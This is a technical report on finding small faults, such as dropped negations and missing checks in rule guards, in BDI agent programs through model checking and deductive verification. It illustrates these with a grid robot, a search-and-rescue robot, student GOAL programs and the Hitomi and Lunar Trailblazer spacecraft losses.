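# Finding small faults in agent programs by formal verification

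## Agent programs, faults and formal verification

An agent program is the code that chooses an autonomous system's next action based on the system's perceptions, beliefs and goals. Researchers have written such programs for satellites, cruise control in cars and inspection robots. Much of the code consists of conditions that must hold before the system takes an action, and one wrong condition can cause harm. If a robot's program tests for "flooded" when it should test for "not flooded", the robot drives into the water it was supposed to avoid. Formal verification uses mathematical logic to look for such mistakes. It determines whether the program can ever do the wrong thing, whereas trial runs show only what the program did on a few occasions.

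The agent program is usually only one part of the system. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2018), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues separate it from the control system, which handles continuous quantities. In their satellite software, the control system handles readings such as a fuel pressure of 65.3, and the agent program handles facts such as "a thruster is broken". This split does much to make verification practical, because a finite set of yes-or-no facts is far easier to search than every possible pressure.

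### Beliefs, goals and guarded rules

Much of the work uses languages built on the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) defines beliefs as the agent's knowledge about itself and its environment, desires as its long-term goals, and intentions as the goals it is currently pursuing. The terms come from psychology, but in the code a belief is a database entry that is either present or absent. "Knowledge" is also slightly too strong a word, because beliefs may be incomplete or wrong, as Dennis and colleagues point out. Much of what follows depends on this.

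Three of these languages are GWENDOLEN, GOAL and Jason. A GWENDOLEN program is a list of plans. Each plan has a trigger, typically a new goal or belief; a guard, which is a condition on the agent's beliefs and goals; and a body, which lists what to do if the guard holds. In a tutorial program in Dennis (2024), *The MCAPL Framework Manual 2024*, a robot has the goal of holding some rubble. Its plan sends it to any square where it believes there may be rubble, unless it also believes there is none. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) describes a GWENDOLEN program for an inspection robot. One version of a plan in that program covers the case where the robot is already on its way to decontamination and should do nothing else.

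Jason programs look much the same, except that Jason programmers call the guard a "context". Yang and Holvoet describe GOAL as mainly rule-based: a GOAL agent derives its action from rules of the form "if condition then action", whereas Jason and GWENDOLEN agents select from a library of plans. A GOAL rule has no trigger, so it can fire again on every cycle for as long as its condition holds. For the study of small faults, these differences matter less than what the languages share, which is a condition that must hold before a situation leads to an action. This report calls that condition a "guard" in all of them.

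The order of the rules matters too. By default, a GOAL agent goes through its rules from the top and acts on the first one it can carry out. GWENDOLEN agents choose plans the same way by default (Dennis, 2017, *Gwendolen Semantics*). A guard that is wrongly true therefore allows a bad action and also stops the agent from reaching the rules below it. If a guard is wrongly false, the agent moves on to a later rule, which the programmer may have meant for a different situation.

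### What "not" means

In an agent program, "not flooded" usually means that the agent cannot derive "flooded" from its beliefs. This is weaker than its meaning in ordinary logic, which is that the square is dry. The weaker meaning rests on the closed-world assumption that whatever the agent cannot show to be true counts as false.

Treating unlisted facts as false saves programmers from listing every dry square in the world, but it can cause errors. *Programming Marbel Agents* (Hindriks, 2022), a guide to GOAL's successor language, gives an example from a world of stacked blocks. A rule counts a block as clear if the agent finds no other block on top of it in its database. The rule gives the right answer only if the database lists every block that sits on another. If one entry is missing, the agent will treat a covered block as clear.

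The rubble robot shows the same thing in a running program. One version has the goal of being done, which it counts as achieved when it either holds rubble or has ruled out every square it believes might contain rubble. It starts with three candidate squares, and the rubble lies on the third. Dennis suggests deleting the third square from the initial beliefs as an exercise, and notes that the program still completes. The code has no typing errors, but the robot finishes after ruling out the other two squares and leaves the rubble on the third.

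Jason has a strong negation as well as a weak one. Williams explains the difference in the lecture course *Robotics and Autonomous Systems*: `not p` means that the agent does not believe p, and `~p` means that it believes p to be false. One plan in the lecture sends a robot to examine a rock if `not battery_charge(low)` holds. If the battery sensor were dead, this guard would be true, because no report of a low charge would arrive. If the plan used `~battery_charge(low)` instead, the guard would be false until the agent had positive grounds for ruling out a low charge. GWENDOLEN, however, uses the tilde for weak negation, so `~B flooded` means "does not believe flooded".

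*Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (2026) rejects the closed-world assumption for robot safety checks because it would lead a verifier to treat an object the sensor missed as nonexistent. The objection is fair, but without the assumption, a robot that moves only where it can prove the ground is dry will stand still whenever it lacks the information to do so.

### The grid robot

A very small program is enough to show most of what can go wrong. The grid robot crosses a 3×3 grid from the top left corner, (0,0), to the bottom right, (2,2). Each label gives the row and then the column, with rows numbered downwards. At most one of the other seven squares is flooded, so there are eight possible worlds, one dry and seven with one flooded square.

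The program has three rules. On each step the robot tries them in order and acts on the first whose guard holds.

- **R1:** if there is a square to the right and it is not flooded, move right.
- **R2:** if there is a square below and it is not flooded, move down.
- **R3:** otherwise, stop.

In GWENDOLEN, R1 might look like this, with `right(X,Y)` as the belief that names the square to the right if there is one:

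`+!at(2,2) [achieve] : {B right(X,Y), ~B flooded(X,Y)} ← move_to(X,Y)`

Only the part after the comma protects the robot from water on the right. Without the tilde in that part, the robot would seek out water instead of avoiding it.

Since the guard tests a belief, the program also needs assumptions about the world: the robot's sensors correctly report whether the squares to the right and below are flooded, its motors take it where the program sends it, and the water stays where it is. Dennis and colleagues state similar assumptions for their own search robot, also on a 3×3 grid. They prove that it finds a trapped person if its sensors are accurate, its motors work and the person does not move.

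With those assumptions in place, anyone can follow the program through all eight worlds by hand:

| Flooded square | Squares the robot visits | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| none, (1,0), (1,1), (2,0) or (2,1) | (0,0), (0,1), (0,2), (1,2), (2,2) | reaches the target |
| (0,1) | (0,0), (1,0), (1,1), (1,2), (2,2) | reaches the target |
| (0,2) | (0,0), (0,1), (1,1), (1,2), (2,2) | reaches the target |
| (1,2) | (0,0), (0,1), (0,2) | stops short |

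The robot reaches the target in seven worlds, stops short of it in one, and never enters water. Each move adds one to either the row or the column, and their sum starts at 0 and cannot exceed 4, so the robot stops after at most four moves.

The robot gets stuck in the world where (1,2) is flooded. R1 takes it along the top row into the corner at (0,2), where there is no cell to the right and there is water below, so only R3 is left. There is a dry route down the left side and along the bottom, but R1 comes before R2 and the program has no rule for going back.

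### Faults, failures and specifications

Winikoff (2014), in *Novice Programmers' Faults & Failures in GOAL Programs*, follows the standard engineering usage, in which a fault is a mistake in the code and a failure is the wrong behaviour that results when the code runs. One fault can cause several failures. In Winikoff's example, a single rule both records a new belief and adopts a new goal. If the rule's condition is too weak, the agent can end up with both a false belief and a goal it should not have. A fault can also cause no failure for a long time if the situation that would trigger it does not arise.

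Such faults are common, at least among beginners. Winikoff tested 55 GOAL programs by first-year students, each meant to collect coloured blocks and deliver them in a given order. Four would not run, ten had no bugs that the tests could find, and 41 were buggy. Winikoff set aside the five worst and found that three quarters of the rest needed six or fewer small edits to fix. Excluding the worst programs raises that figure, but even with them included, most of the buggy programs needed only a few small edits. The Winikoff result may not apply to more experienced programmers, such as aerospace engineers.

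To call a behaviour wrong, we need to say what would have been right. A specification does this precisely by stating in logic what the program must and must not do. Specifications for agent programs mostly use temporal logic, which adds symbols for time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not" (¬). Two of these symbols are enough for most purposes. □ means "always", at every moment from now on, and ◇ means "eventually", at some moment from now on.

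With these signs Dennis and colleagues write the two basic kinds of requirement. A safety property says that something bad never happens: □¬bad. A liveness property says that something good eventually happens: ◇good. For the grid robot, the safety property is

□¬in_water

where `in_water` is true whenever the robot stands on the flooded square. The natural liveness property is ◇at_target.

The program satisfies the first specification in all eight worlds, but it fails the second in the world with water on (1,2). Whether the stop at (0,2) is a failure therefore depends on the specification. If the designers asked only that the robot stay dry, the program is correct and the stop is the cautious behaviour they wanted. If they also required the robot to arrive wherever a dry route exists, the program has a fault, which lies in the design of the rules rather than in a mistyped guard. Here, calling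 the grid robot's program "correct" means only that the robot stays dry. A robot that never left (0,0) would also meet this standard, so designers usually want a liveness property as well.

The run through that one world is also a counterexample, a concrete run or state in which a property fails. For ◇at_target, it consists of the flooded square (1,2) and the path (0,0), (0,1), (0,2), stop. A programmer can use it to decide where to start looking for the fault, which is harder with only the verdict "property false".

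Many properties of agent programs concern the agent's beliefs, not the world. A sample property in Dennis's manual requires that a medic robot never believe `bad`, which stands for whatever the designers want to rule out. Dennis and colleagues defend this choice because they want to establish that an agent never deliberately picks an option it believes to be unsafe. They say the resulting guarantee covers the system's decisions and not their effects on the world. The distinction makes no difference for the grid robot as long as its sensors are right. With a broken sensor, the robot could sit in deep water and still satisfy "never believes it is in water".

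The same kind of logic is now used for agents built on large language models. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) surveys methods in which the basic facts include whether a user has logged in, whether private data has leaked and whether the agent has overspent its budget. For any agent, the question is whether the model M of the system satisfies the specification φ, written M ⊨ φ.

### Some runs or all of them

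A test checks what a program does in one situation. It can reveal a fault, but a pass doesn't show that the program works in situations nobody tried. Winikoff's tests were unusually thorough. There were more than 7,300, and they included every starting arrangement, within fixed limits on rooms and colours, for tasks with two or three blocks to deliver. A program that went wrong only with four blocks would still have passed. In their survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) conclude that testing and simulation alone are not enough to ensure that autonomous robots behave correctly.

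Verification covers all the runs that the stated assumptions allow. The grid robot's rules are deterministic and there are only eight worlds, so testing each world once amounts to a complete verification. If any number of the seven squares can be flooded, there are 2⁷ = 128 worlds, which are tedious to test by hand but easy for a computer. A 10×10 grid with the same rules has 2⁹⁸, or about 3 × 10²⁹, worlds, which is too many to test one by one.

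The two main ways to avoid this problem are model checking and deductive verification. Model checking automatically searches every state the program can reach. Deductive verification proves, usually with the help of an automatic solver, that the code meets its specification for all inputs. Such a proof is short for the safety of the grid robot. The robot starts on a dry square, and the only two rules that move it both require the next square to be dry, so it never enters water, however large the grid is and however many squares are flooded.

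## How one changed condition alters what an agent does

The proof that the grid robot never enters water fails if the condition "not flooded" is wrong in either of the rules that move it. Suppose a programmer makes a mistake in R1 but leaves R2 and R3 unchanged. Omitting only the word "not" is a dropped negation, which reverses the condition. Omitting the whole condition is a dropped check, so the program no longer tests the square to the right. These two small faults make the program go wrong in different worlds and at different times.

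### Two faults in R1

With the negation dropped, R1 moves the robot right if there is a square to the right and it is flooded. On a dry grid this guard is never true, so R2 takes the robot down the left side to (2,0), where there is no square below and R3 stops it. If (1,1) is flooded, the robot goes down to (1,0) and then drives into the water on its right.

Without the check, R1 makes the robot move right whenever there is a square to the right. The robot follows the top row to (0,2) whatever is in the way, then goes down the right-hand side if (1,2) is dry.

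| Flooded square | Correct program | R1 with dropped negation | R1 with dropped check |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | reaches the target | stops at (2,0) | reaches the target |
| (0,1) | reaches the target | enters water | enters water |
| (0,2) | reaches the target | stops at (2,0) | enters water |
| (1,0) | reaches the target | stops at (0,0) | reaches the target |
| (1,1) | reaches the target | enters water | reaches the target |
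| (1,2) | stops at (0,2) | stops at (2,0) | stops at (0,2) |
| (2,0) | reaches the target | stops at (1,0) | reaches the target |
| (2,1) | reaches the target | enters water | reaches the target |

The program with the dropped negation enters water in three worlds and reaches the target in none. It cannot reach the target because the right-hand column is two moves to the right, the faulty R1 moves right only into water, and at most one square is flooded. Its first action is wrong in all eight worlds. When (0,1) is dry, the robot goes down or stays where it is instead of moving right, and when (0,1) is flooded, it drives into the water instead of going down. Anyone who ran this program once, even on a dry grid, would see the robot stop in the wrong corner.

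The program with the dropped check enters water in two worlds and does what the correct program does in the other six. If the water does not disable it, the robot drives through and reaches the target in those two worlds as well. Recording only arrivals would then give the same results for both programs.

An inverted condition on a rule that fires often therefore shows up immediately, while a missing check has no visible effect until the hazard appears. How visible a fault is also depends on the specification. The dropped negation violates the liveness property ◇at_target in all eight worlds, but it violates the safety property □¬in_water in only three. Checking only the safety property would not reveal the fault on a grid without water.

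### An inverted condition in an emergency rule

A dropped negation can be just as silent as a dropped check if it is in a rule that the agent seldom uses. Suppose the designers install an alarm and a refuge beside the grid, and put an emergency rule above R1:

- **R0:** if the alarm sounds and the refuge is not flooded, go to the refuge.

Without the "not", R0 sends the robot to the refuge only when the refuge is flooded. As long as no alarm sounds, the guard of R0 is false in both versions, and the robot crosses the grid in all eight worlds. Once the alarm sounds, the faulty program does the wrong thing every time. If the refuge is dry, the robot ignores the alarm and keeps crossing the grid. If the refuge is flooded, the robot drives into it, whereas the correct program would have moved on to R1.

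The missing word is the same as in R1, but the rest of the guard holds less often. There is a square to the right on the first step of every run, while an alarm may sound once a year. An emergency rule is also a bad place for a fault because something else has usually gone wrong by the time the agent needs the rule.

### Wrong signs in two spacecraft

A similar mistake helped to destroy Hitomi, an X-ray astronomy satellite that the Japanese space agency JAXA launched on 17 February 2016. The fault was a wrong sign in a table of numbers rather than an inverted guard. The numbers controlled the thrusters in the satellite's emergency mode, so the error caused damage only when that mode came on.

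According to JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016), the satellite needed new thruster settings because extending a long structure carrying instruments changed its mass properties. An operator at a support company prepared the settings with two software tools. The first tool produced some negative numbers, which the operator had to make positive before entering them in the second. The operator had never done this job before and did not know about the conversion, and there was no manual. Six of the 24 numbers were entered with the wrong sign. The company did not check the result in its simulator, and JAXA ordered the upload on 28 February without noticing that the check had been skipped.

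The numbers determine how long each of the four thrusters fires when the control software commands a turn. JAXA explains the effect with simplified values. For a turn in the negative direction about one axis, thrusters 2 and 4 should fire for 100 seconds each and thrusters 1 and 3 not at all. With the wrong signs, the calculation gave −100 for thrusters 2 and 4 and 0 for the others. A step meant to save fuel then subtracted the smallest of the four values from each of them. That left 100 seconds for thrusters 1 and 3 and none for 2 and 4, which is the pattern for a turn in the positive direction, so a command to slow the spin could speed it up.

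On 26 March, 27 days after the upload, the control software wrongly estimated that the satellite was rotating at about 21.7 degrees an hour, when it was still. The software used the reaction wheels, which turn the craft by spinning, to counter this supposed rotation, and so made the satellite rotate. The wheels gathered momentum until they reached their limit, and the software switched to the emergency mode, which was supposed to stop the rotation with the thrusters and point the satellite at the Sun. Instead, the thrusters made it spin faster until the solar panels broke off. The last transmission came before the switch, so JAXA had to reconstruct these final minutes by simulation, which produced the runaway spin when run with the faulty settings.

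NASA lost its Lunar Trailblazer probe in a similar way in February 2025, a day after launch. NASA's *Lunar Trailblazer Anomaly Review Board Report* (2025) describes a sign error in a fixed value that the probe's safe mode used to point the solar panels. Engineers had defined each panel's axis of rotation as pointing out of the spacecraft instead of in. This reversed the direction of a positive angle, so safe mode turned the panels away from the Sun. The operations team corrected the panels in flight but not the stored setting, so every reset turned them away again.

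Both accidents had more than one cause. Hitomi would not have needed its thrusters if the software had estimated the rotation correctly. Lunar Trailblazer kept resetting because of other faults, including a wrong voltage limit, and the review board thought the team could have recovered from any one of the problems given enough time. In both cases, though, the wrong sign was in the mode the spacecraft relied on once other things had failed.

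### Where the old and new guards differ

As with the grid robot's faults, a changed guard can affect any agent only in a state where the old and new guards have different truth values. If g is the correct guard and g′ the faulty one, these are the states where g ⊕ g′ is true. The sign ⊕ means "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one side is true.

Kuhn (1998), in *Fault Classes and Error Detection in Specification Based Testing*, compares a logical condition with a faulty version of it to work out when the fault changes its value. One example is the condition "p and q, or r", with q mistakenly replaced by "not q". Of the eight possible combinations of values for p, q and r, the two versions differ only in the two where p is true and r is false. In the other six, the rest of the condition hides the fault. If p is false, "p and q" and "p and not q" are both false, and if r is true, the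 whole condition is true either way.

Guards in agent programs are mostly lists of conditions that must all hold. With ∧ for "and", such a guard is

g = c₁ ∧ c₂ ∧ … ∧ cₙ

Let c₁ be "not flooded". Dropping the negation replaces c₁ with its opposite, ¬c₁. If any of the other conditions is false, both versions are false and the fault has no effect. If they are all true, one version is true and the other false. So

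g ⊕ g′ = c₂ ∧ … ∧ cₙ

Dropping the check removes c₁ and leaves the rest. If c₁ is true, its absence makes no difference. The two versions differ only if c₁ is false and everything else is true:

g ⊕ g′ = ¬c₁ ∧ c₂ ∧ … ∧ cₙ

Suppose the n conditions are independent and each is true half the time. Dropping the "not" then changes the guard's value in 1 case in 2ⁿ⁻¹, and dropping the check changes it in 1 case in 2ⁿ, so each extra condition makes both faults harder to see. With two conditions, as in R1, the rates are 1 in 2 and 1 in 4. With five, they are 1 in 16 and 1 in 32.

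On these figures, a dropped check changes the guard's value only half as often as a dropped negation. In practice the gap is usually much wider, because hazards are rare. Suppose the rest of the guard holds with probability r and the square is flooded with probability h, independently of the rest. A dropped negation then changes the guard's value with probability r, and a dropped check with probability r × h. On the grid robot's first step there is always a square to the right, so r is 1. If the eight worlds are equally likely, h is 1/8. The dropped negation therefore changes the guard's value in all eight worlds, and the dropped check changes it in one.

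The same formula explains why faults in the emergency rule, R0, rarely have an effect. If the alarm sounds on one step in 10,000, a dropped negation in R0 changes the guard only on those steps. A dropped check would change it only when the alarm sounds and the refuge is flooded. If the refuge is flooded one time in eight, independently of the alarm, that happens on one step in 80,000.

The two faults also cause different kinds of error. A dropped check can only make a guard too weak, so that it is true in some states where it should be false. A dropped negation makes the guard too weak in some states and too strong, or wrongly false, in others. When the negation is dropped and (1,1) is flooded, R1 is wrongly false at (0,0), so the robot goes down to (1,0). R1 is wrongly true there, so the robot drives into the water.

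The correct robot never visits (1,0) in that world, which matters for working out which states are reachable. The faulty program behaves exactly like the correct one until its first wrong action, so that action must come in a state that the correct program also reaches. After that, the faulty program can reach states that the correct program never would, and it can miss states that the correct program reaches. When (0,2) is flooded, the robot with the dropped check drives into it, while the robot with the dropped negation goes down the left side and never comes near it.

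### From a wrong guard to harm

Even in a reachable state, a wrong guard does not always lead to harm. For harm to occur, the agent must get as far as the faulty rule, the wrong value must change what the agent does, and the changed action must be bad.

Rule order often breaks this chain. Suppose R1 is correct and the programmer has dropped the check from R2, so that the robot may move down into water. If (1,0) is flooded, the guard of R2 is wrongly true at the start, but R1 comes first and moves the robot right. If (1,1) is flooded, the same thing happens one square further on. If (1,2) is flooded, the robot reaches the corner at (0,2), where R1 is false and R2 sends it into the water. The guard is wrong somewhere along the robot's path in all three worlds, but it does harm only in the last, where the robot should have stopped.

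GOAL has another such safeguard. Winikoff explains that a rule can fire only if both its own condition and the preconditions of its actions hold. A condition that is wrongly true therefore has no effect when the action it allows is impossible.

Even if the agent acts on a wrong choice, the harm may come later or not at all. On a dry grid, the robot whose rule is missing a negation chooses wrongly from the first step but never gets wet. If a faulty rule adopts a wrong goal, other rules then act on that goal, so the visible failure can be some distance from the fault.

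In one of the student programs that Winikoff debugged, the agent fetched block 44 from a room, delivered it, went back to the same room and tried to go to block 44 again, over and over. The movement command was correct, but the rule that adopted the goal of reaching a block was missing a condition. It checked that the block had the next colour needed, that the agent's records placed it in the current room, and that the agent was holding nothing, but not whether the agent had already delivered the block. The program already kept a list of delivered blocks, so the simplest repair was to add `not(gone(Block))` to the rule's condition.

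This is a dropped check in a real agent program. As the formula predicts, its absence changes what the agent does only if all the other conditions hold for a block that is already gone. That can happen only when the agent needs a second block of the same colour while it is in the room where it found the first, so a delivery list with no repeated colours would never expose the fault.

### Which faults students left in their programs

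The example is typical of what Winikoff found. Of the 36 faulty programs in the analysis, 31 had at least one fault in a condition or in the order of the rules, and 14 had no other kind of fault. Guards were too weak in 15 programs and too strong in 7. The rules were in the wrong order in 19. Order and conditions are closely connected, because order matters only when more than one guard can be true at a time.

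In 29 of the 36 programs, at least one fault led the agent to select the wrong action or left it with no action it could perform. The wrong choices were mostly easy to recognise.

A companion analysis of the same assignment gives a finer breakdown. Savarimuthu and Winikoff, in *Mutation Operators for the GOAL Agent Language*, asked which small standard edits, known as mutation operators, would turn a correct program into each of the faulty ones. They counted 130 such edits:

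| Edit that would produce the fault | Times needed |
|---|---|
| remove a "not" | 0 |
| add a "not" | 1 |
| delete a condition or part of one | 31 |
| put a rule in the wrong place | 45 |
| delete a whole rule | 29 |
| other edits | 24 |

The count is rough. It leaves out faults that the standard edits could not produce, such as unnecessary conditions, and four very faulty programs, which needed between 11 and 22 edits each, have a large effect on it. Still, the difference between 31 missing conditions and no missing "not" is large, and it fits the finding that guards were more often too weak than too strong.

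Students may have dropped negations and repaired them before handing in their programs. Winikoff had only the submitted versions, and acknowledges that the bugs that are easier to fix may have disappeared by then. The grid robot suggests why a dropped negation would be among them. A student whose agent went the wrong way on its first step would notice and repair the rule, while a student who had forgotten a check might see several perfect runs and submit the program. The figures therefore reflect which faults survive a programmer's own trials more than which faults programmers make. The surviving faults are arguably more important to anyone deciding what a verifier should look for.

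The students also all wrote a single agent for the same task, in the same language, starting from the same partly written program with comments on what to add. Their work is good evidence that faults in conditions remain in agent programs that their programmers consider finished, but it doesn't show how common missing checks or inverted conditions are in other programs, such as satellite software. The task also had no emergencies, so the students had little chance to make the kind of fault that stays hidden in a rule like R0.

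Evidence from ordinary software suggests that experienced programmers forget conditions too. Kuhn lists failing to validate input or check preconditions among the most common programming errors. He cites an investigation by Marick, who found that about half of the faults in bug reports posted on Usenet, an early internet discussion network, were omissions. In *Towards a better understanding of testing if conditionals* (2012), Nath, Merkel and colleagues examined how developers of seven open-source programs had repaired faulty "if" conditions. The most common repair changed something within a single part of the condition, for example `>` to `>=`. The next most common added a missing part. In one such repair, a rule that had responded to any click on a status display was changed to require a double click.

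The first group's lead is somewhat inflated because Nath and colleagues could not filter out every edit that only renamed a variable or tidied the code. This problem does not affect the second group in the same way, since adding a condition normally changes what the program does.

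## Model checking: searching every run of the program

A missing condition does harm only in certain states, and a programmer who runs the program a few times may never reach one. Model checking finds these states by exhaustive search. A model checker starts from every state the program can begin in, works out every state that can come next, and continues until there are no new ones. If a state violates the specification, the checker returns the run that led to it.

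### States, transitions and the search

The search needs an exact description of what the system can do. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (Yang and Holvoet, 2024) uses the standard one, a transition system. It has a set of states, some of them initial, and a set of actions. Transitions link each state to the states that an action can lead to, and a label on each state lists the basic facts that are true there. A path starts in an initial state and follows the transitions until it can go no further.

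For the grid robot, a state consists of the flooded square, if any, and the robot's position. There are eight initial states, one for each world, all with the robot at (0,0). Rules R1 to R3 define the transitions, and the labels use only two facts, `in_water` and `at_target`.

The search for a violation of □¬in_water goes like this:

1. Put the initial states on a list.
2. Take the first state off the list. If `in_water` is true there, stop and return the path that led to it.
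3. Otherwise, work out every state that can come next and add the new ones to the end of the list.
4. Go back to step 2. If the list is empty, the property holds.

Step 3 adds only new states, so a robot that stands still cannot keep the search going forever. New states go to the end of the list, so the search checks every state one move away before any state two moves away, and the first counterexample it finds is a shortest one.

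For the correct program, the search finds 8 states at the start, 8 after one move, 8 after two, 7 after three and 7 after four. The count drops from 8 to 7 because the robot stops at (0,2) in the world with water on (1,2). That makes 38 reachable pairs of world and position. The robot is dry in all of them, so the property holds.

If R1 has lost its check, the search ends almost at once. The eight initial states are safe, but one of the eight states after the first move is not. In this one-move counterexample, the flooded square is (0,1) and the robot starts at (0,0). R1 fires, and the robot moves into the water. Finding the fault did not depend on a test run happening to use that world.

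Dropping the negation from R1 gives the same counterexample. The trace leads the programmer to R1 and to a state where its guard is wrongly true, but they still have to read the guard to see whether a word or a whole condition is missing.

### Branching on what the agent cannot control

Each state of the grid robot has only one successor, because the program is deterministic and the water doesn't move. But with the emergency rule R0, each state on the grid needs two successors, because the alarm may or may not sound on any step.

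Suppose the refuge can be flooded or dry in each of the eight worlds, and a robot that reaches the refuge stays there. The correct program then has 84 reachable states, with 76 on the grid (twice the earlier 38) and 8 in the dry refuge. The program without the "not" in R0 also has 84, but the last 8 are in the flooded refuge. In its shortest counterexample, again one move long, the refuge is flooded, the alarm sounds on the first step, and the robot drives in.

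In the previous section, the alarm sounded on one step in 10,000, so the fault stayed hidden in ordinary use. The search covers both the branch with the alarm and the branch without it, regardless of how often the alarm sounds. This is the main reason to use a model checker on rules that an agent seldom needs.

### Turning the property into an automaton

Looking for a single bad state is enough to check a safety property, but not a liveness property such as ◇at_target. No single state shows that the robot will never arrive, so a violation is an entire run in which it never does.

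The general method handles both kinds of property by searching for a run that satisfies the negation of the specification. The model checker translates the negation into a Büchi automaton, a machine that moves from state to state as a run unfolds. Some of its states are accepting, and it accepts an infinite run if it can pass through an accepting state infinitely often.

The negation of ◇at_target is □¬at_target, "the robot is never at the target". Its automaton has one state, which is accepting, and one transition, which loops back to that state and is available only while the robot is not at the target. The checker then searches the system and the automaton together. Each combined state pairs a system state with an automaton state, and both must move at every step. If the automaton has no available transition, that branch of the search ends.

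Of the grid robot's 38 states, 7 are at the target, where the automaton has no transition. That leaves 31 combined states. A violation is now a loop that is reachable from the start and passes through an accepting state. The only one is in the world with water on (1,2), where R3 keeps the robot at (0,2) forever. Counterexamples to liveness properties usually have this form, a path followed by a loop.

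For □¬in_water, the automaton has two states. It stays in the first until the robot is in the water, then moves to the second, which is accepting, and remains there. With the correct program, it never leaves the first state, so it accepts no run and the property holds.

The combined search can be much larger than the search of the system alone. Its size is at most the number of system states times the number of automaton states, and the automaton can grow exponentially with the length of the formula.

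A person or another program can check a counterexample by replaying it. *SV-LIB 1.0* (Beyer, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) defines a common file format in which a verifier records the failing run as a "violation witness" that a separate tool can confirm. A single run can't show that a program is correct, so the format has a separate kind of witness for correctness, which may include facts that hold on every pass through a loop.

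### Running the real agent code

The transition system for three rules is easy to write by hand, but a handwritten model of a larger program can contain its own mistakes. It can also hide a fault in the program. A modeller who knows that the robot should avoid water may write "not flooded" in the model where the program has "flooded", and the checker will then miss the fault.

Writing a model by hand is also a lot of work. *Agentproof* (2026) describes an email-sorting workflow with eight steps and seven connections. A handwritten model of it for SPIN, a widely used model checker, takes about 60 lines. *Agentproof* presents a tool that extracts the model from the workflow's code instead.

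Program model checking avoids the separate model by running the program itself. For BDI agents, the main tool is Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF). *A Flexible Framework for Verifying Agent Programs* (Dennis, Farwer and colleagues, 2008) describes its design. The agent program runs in an interpreter written in Java, and the interpreter runs in Java PathFinder (JPF), a special version of the virtual machine that executes Java programs. An ordinary virtual machine carries out one run, whereas JPF saves the state wherever more than one thing could happen next, follows one option to the end, then goes back and follows the others. If it finds an error, it reports all the steps that led there.

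AJPF adds a language for stating properties of agents. To keep the search small, it checks a property only after each full reasoning cycle, ignoring the interpreter's intermediate steps. Luckcuck and colleagues point out that AJPF checks the same code that the agent will run, and does so before deployment, so the check does not slow the agent down.

An agent that receives no perceptions will never reach most of its rules, so the checker also needs a source of perceptions. In their satellite work, Dennis and colleagues listed every belief that the sensors could give the agent, then wrote a small environment that selects from the list at random each time the agent acts. A normal run would produce one arbitrary sequence of events. Under AJPF, every call to the random number generator becomes a branching point, and the search follows all the outcomes. The environment contains no physics or probabilities.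 It also simplifies timing by changing perceptions only when the agent acts, as if reasoning took no time.

This way of supplying perceptions can also make the search much smaller. The grid robot has about 3 × 10²⁹ possible worlds on a 10×10 grid, but its rules use only its position and two sensor reports, for the squares to the right and below. There are 100 positions and at most four combinations of reports, so a checker that branches on the reports needs no more than 400 states. The result is the same as checking every world, because the robot never goes back and its sensors never report on the same square twice.

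The search now contains no water, only reports of water, and the property has to change accordingly. AJPF's property language has operators for this. **B** f means that the agent believes f, in the sense that it can derive f from its beliefs. **G** f means that it has f as a goal, **I** f that it has also selected a plan for that goal, and **A** f that f was the last action it took to change its environment. The safety property □¬bad, for instance, becomes □¬**B** bad. For the grid robot, a useful version is

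□(**A** move_right → ¬**B** flooded_right)

where `flooded_right` stands for the report that the robot had when it chose the action. If R1 has lost its check, this property fails on the first step on which the sensor reports water.

Dennis and colleagues proved a similar property of a cruise-control agent: it accelerates only when it believes it is a safe distance from the car in front. The search covered even the case where the driver brakes and accelerates at the same time, which a faulty sensor could report.

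### A search-and-rescue robot

A worked example in the same study is a robot that looks for a person buried under rubble on a 3×3 grid. The robot has the goal `leave`, and it tries the following plans in order:

| Plan | Guard | Action |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | the robot is not yet on a square, and some square is unchecked | go to an unchecked square |
| P2 | it is on a square, sees no human there, does not believe the area is empty, and another square is unchecked | record this square as empty and go to an unchecked one |
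| P3 | the same as P2, but no other square is unchecked | record this square as empty |
| P4 | it is on a square and sees a human there | record that it has found the human |
| P5 | it believes the area is empty | leave |

In GWENDOLEN, the guard of P2 is

`{B at(X,Y), ~B human(X,Y), ~B area_empty, B unchecked(X1,Y1)}`

The robot concludes that the area is empty if it believes every square is empty. When it finds the human, it messages a second robot that lifts rubble.

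The main property is that the robot leaves only for a good reason. If it believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found the human or that the area is empty:

□(**B** can_leave → (**B** found ∨ **B** area_empty))

The environment reports at random that the robot does or does not see a human. AJPF explored all the combinations and verified the property. It also verified that if the robot never believes it sees a human, it will eventually believe it has visited every square. The property language cannot express "every square", so the formula names all nine.

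This coverage property allowed Dennis and colleagues to prove that the robot finds the person, under the assumptions about sensors, motors and a motionless person given earlier. They used an automatic theorem prover for this step instead of another search. The proof fails if the person can move, because the two could keep missing each other.

As an illustration that is not from the study, suppose a programmer leaves out the tilde before `B human(X,Y)` in P2, so that P2 applies only if the robot does see a human. If the robot finds the person on its first square, P2 and P4 both apply. P2 comes first, so the robot records the square as empty and drives on. If the robot finds nobody there, it stays where it is because no plan applies. P2 and P4 require a human, P1 requires a robot that is not yet on a square, P3 requires all the other squares to be checked, and P5 requires an empty area.

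Checking the main property does not reveal this fault. In some of the runs that AJPF explores, the sensor reports a human on each of the first eight squares and nobody on the ninth. The faulty robot records all nine as empty and leaves believing the area is empty, which the property allows. An exhaustive search can find only violations of the properties that someone has specified. Checking the coverage property does reveal the fault, with a short counterexample in which the robot enters its first square, sees nobody and never moves again.

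*A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* describes a property that was too weak. The inspection robot's agent had to inspect every waypoint. For each waypoint, the property required the robot to eventually carry out an inspection after arriving there. The action `inspect` did not name the waypoint, so a robot that skipped the inspection at waypoint 4 could still satisfy that waypoint's property by inspecting waypoint 5. The researchers therefore added a version based on the agent's record of which waypoints it had inspected.

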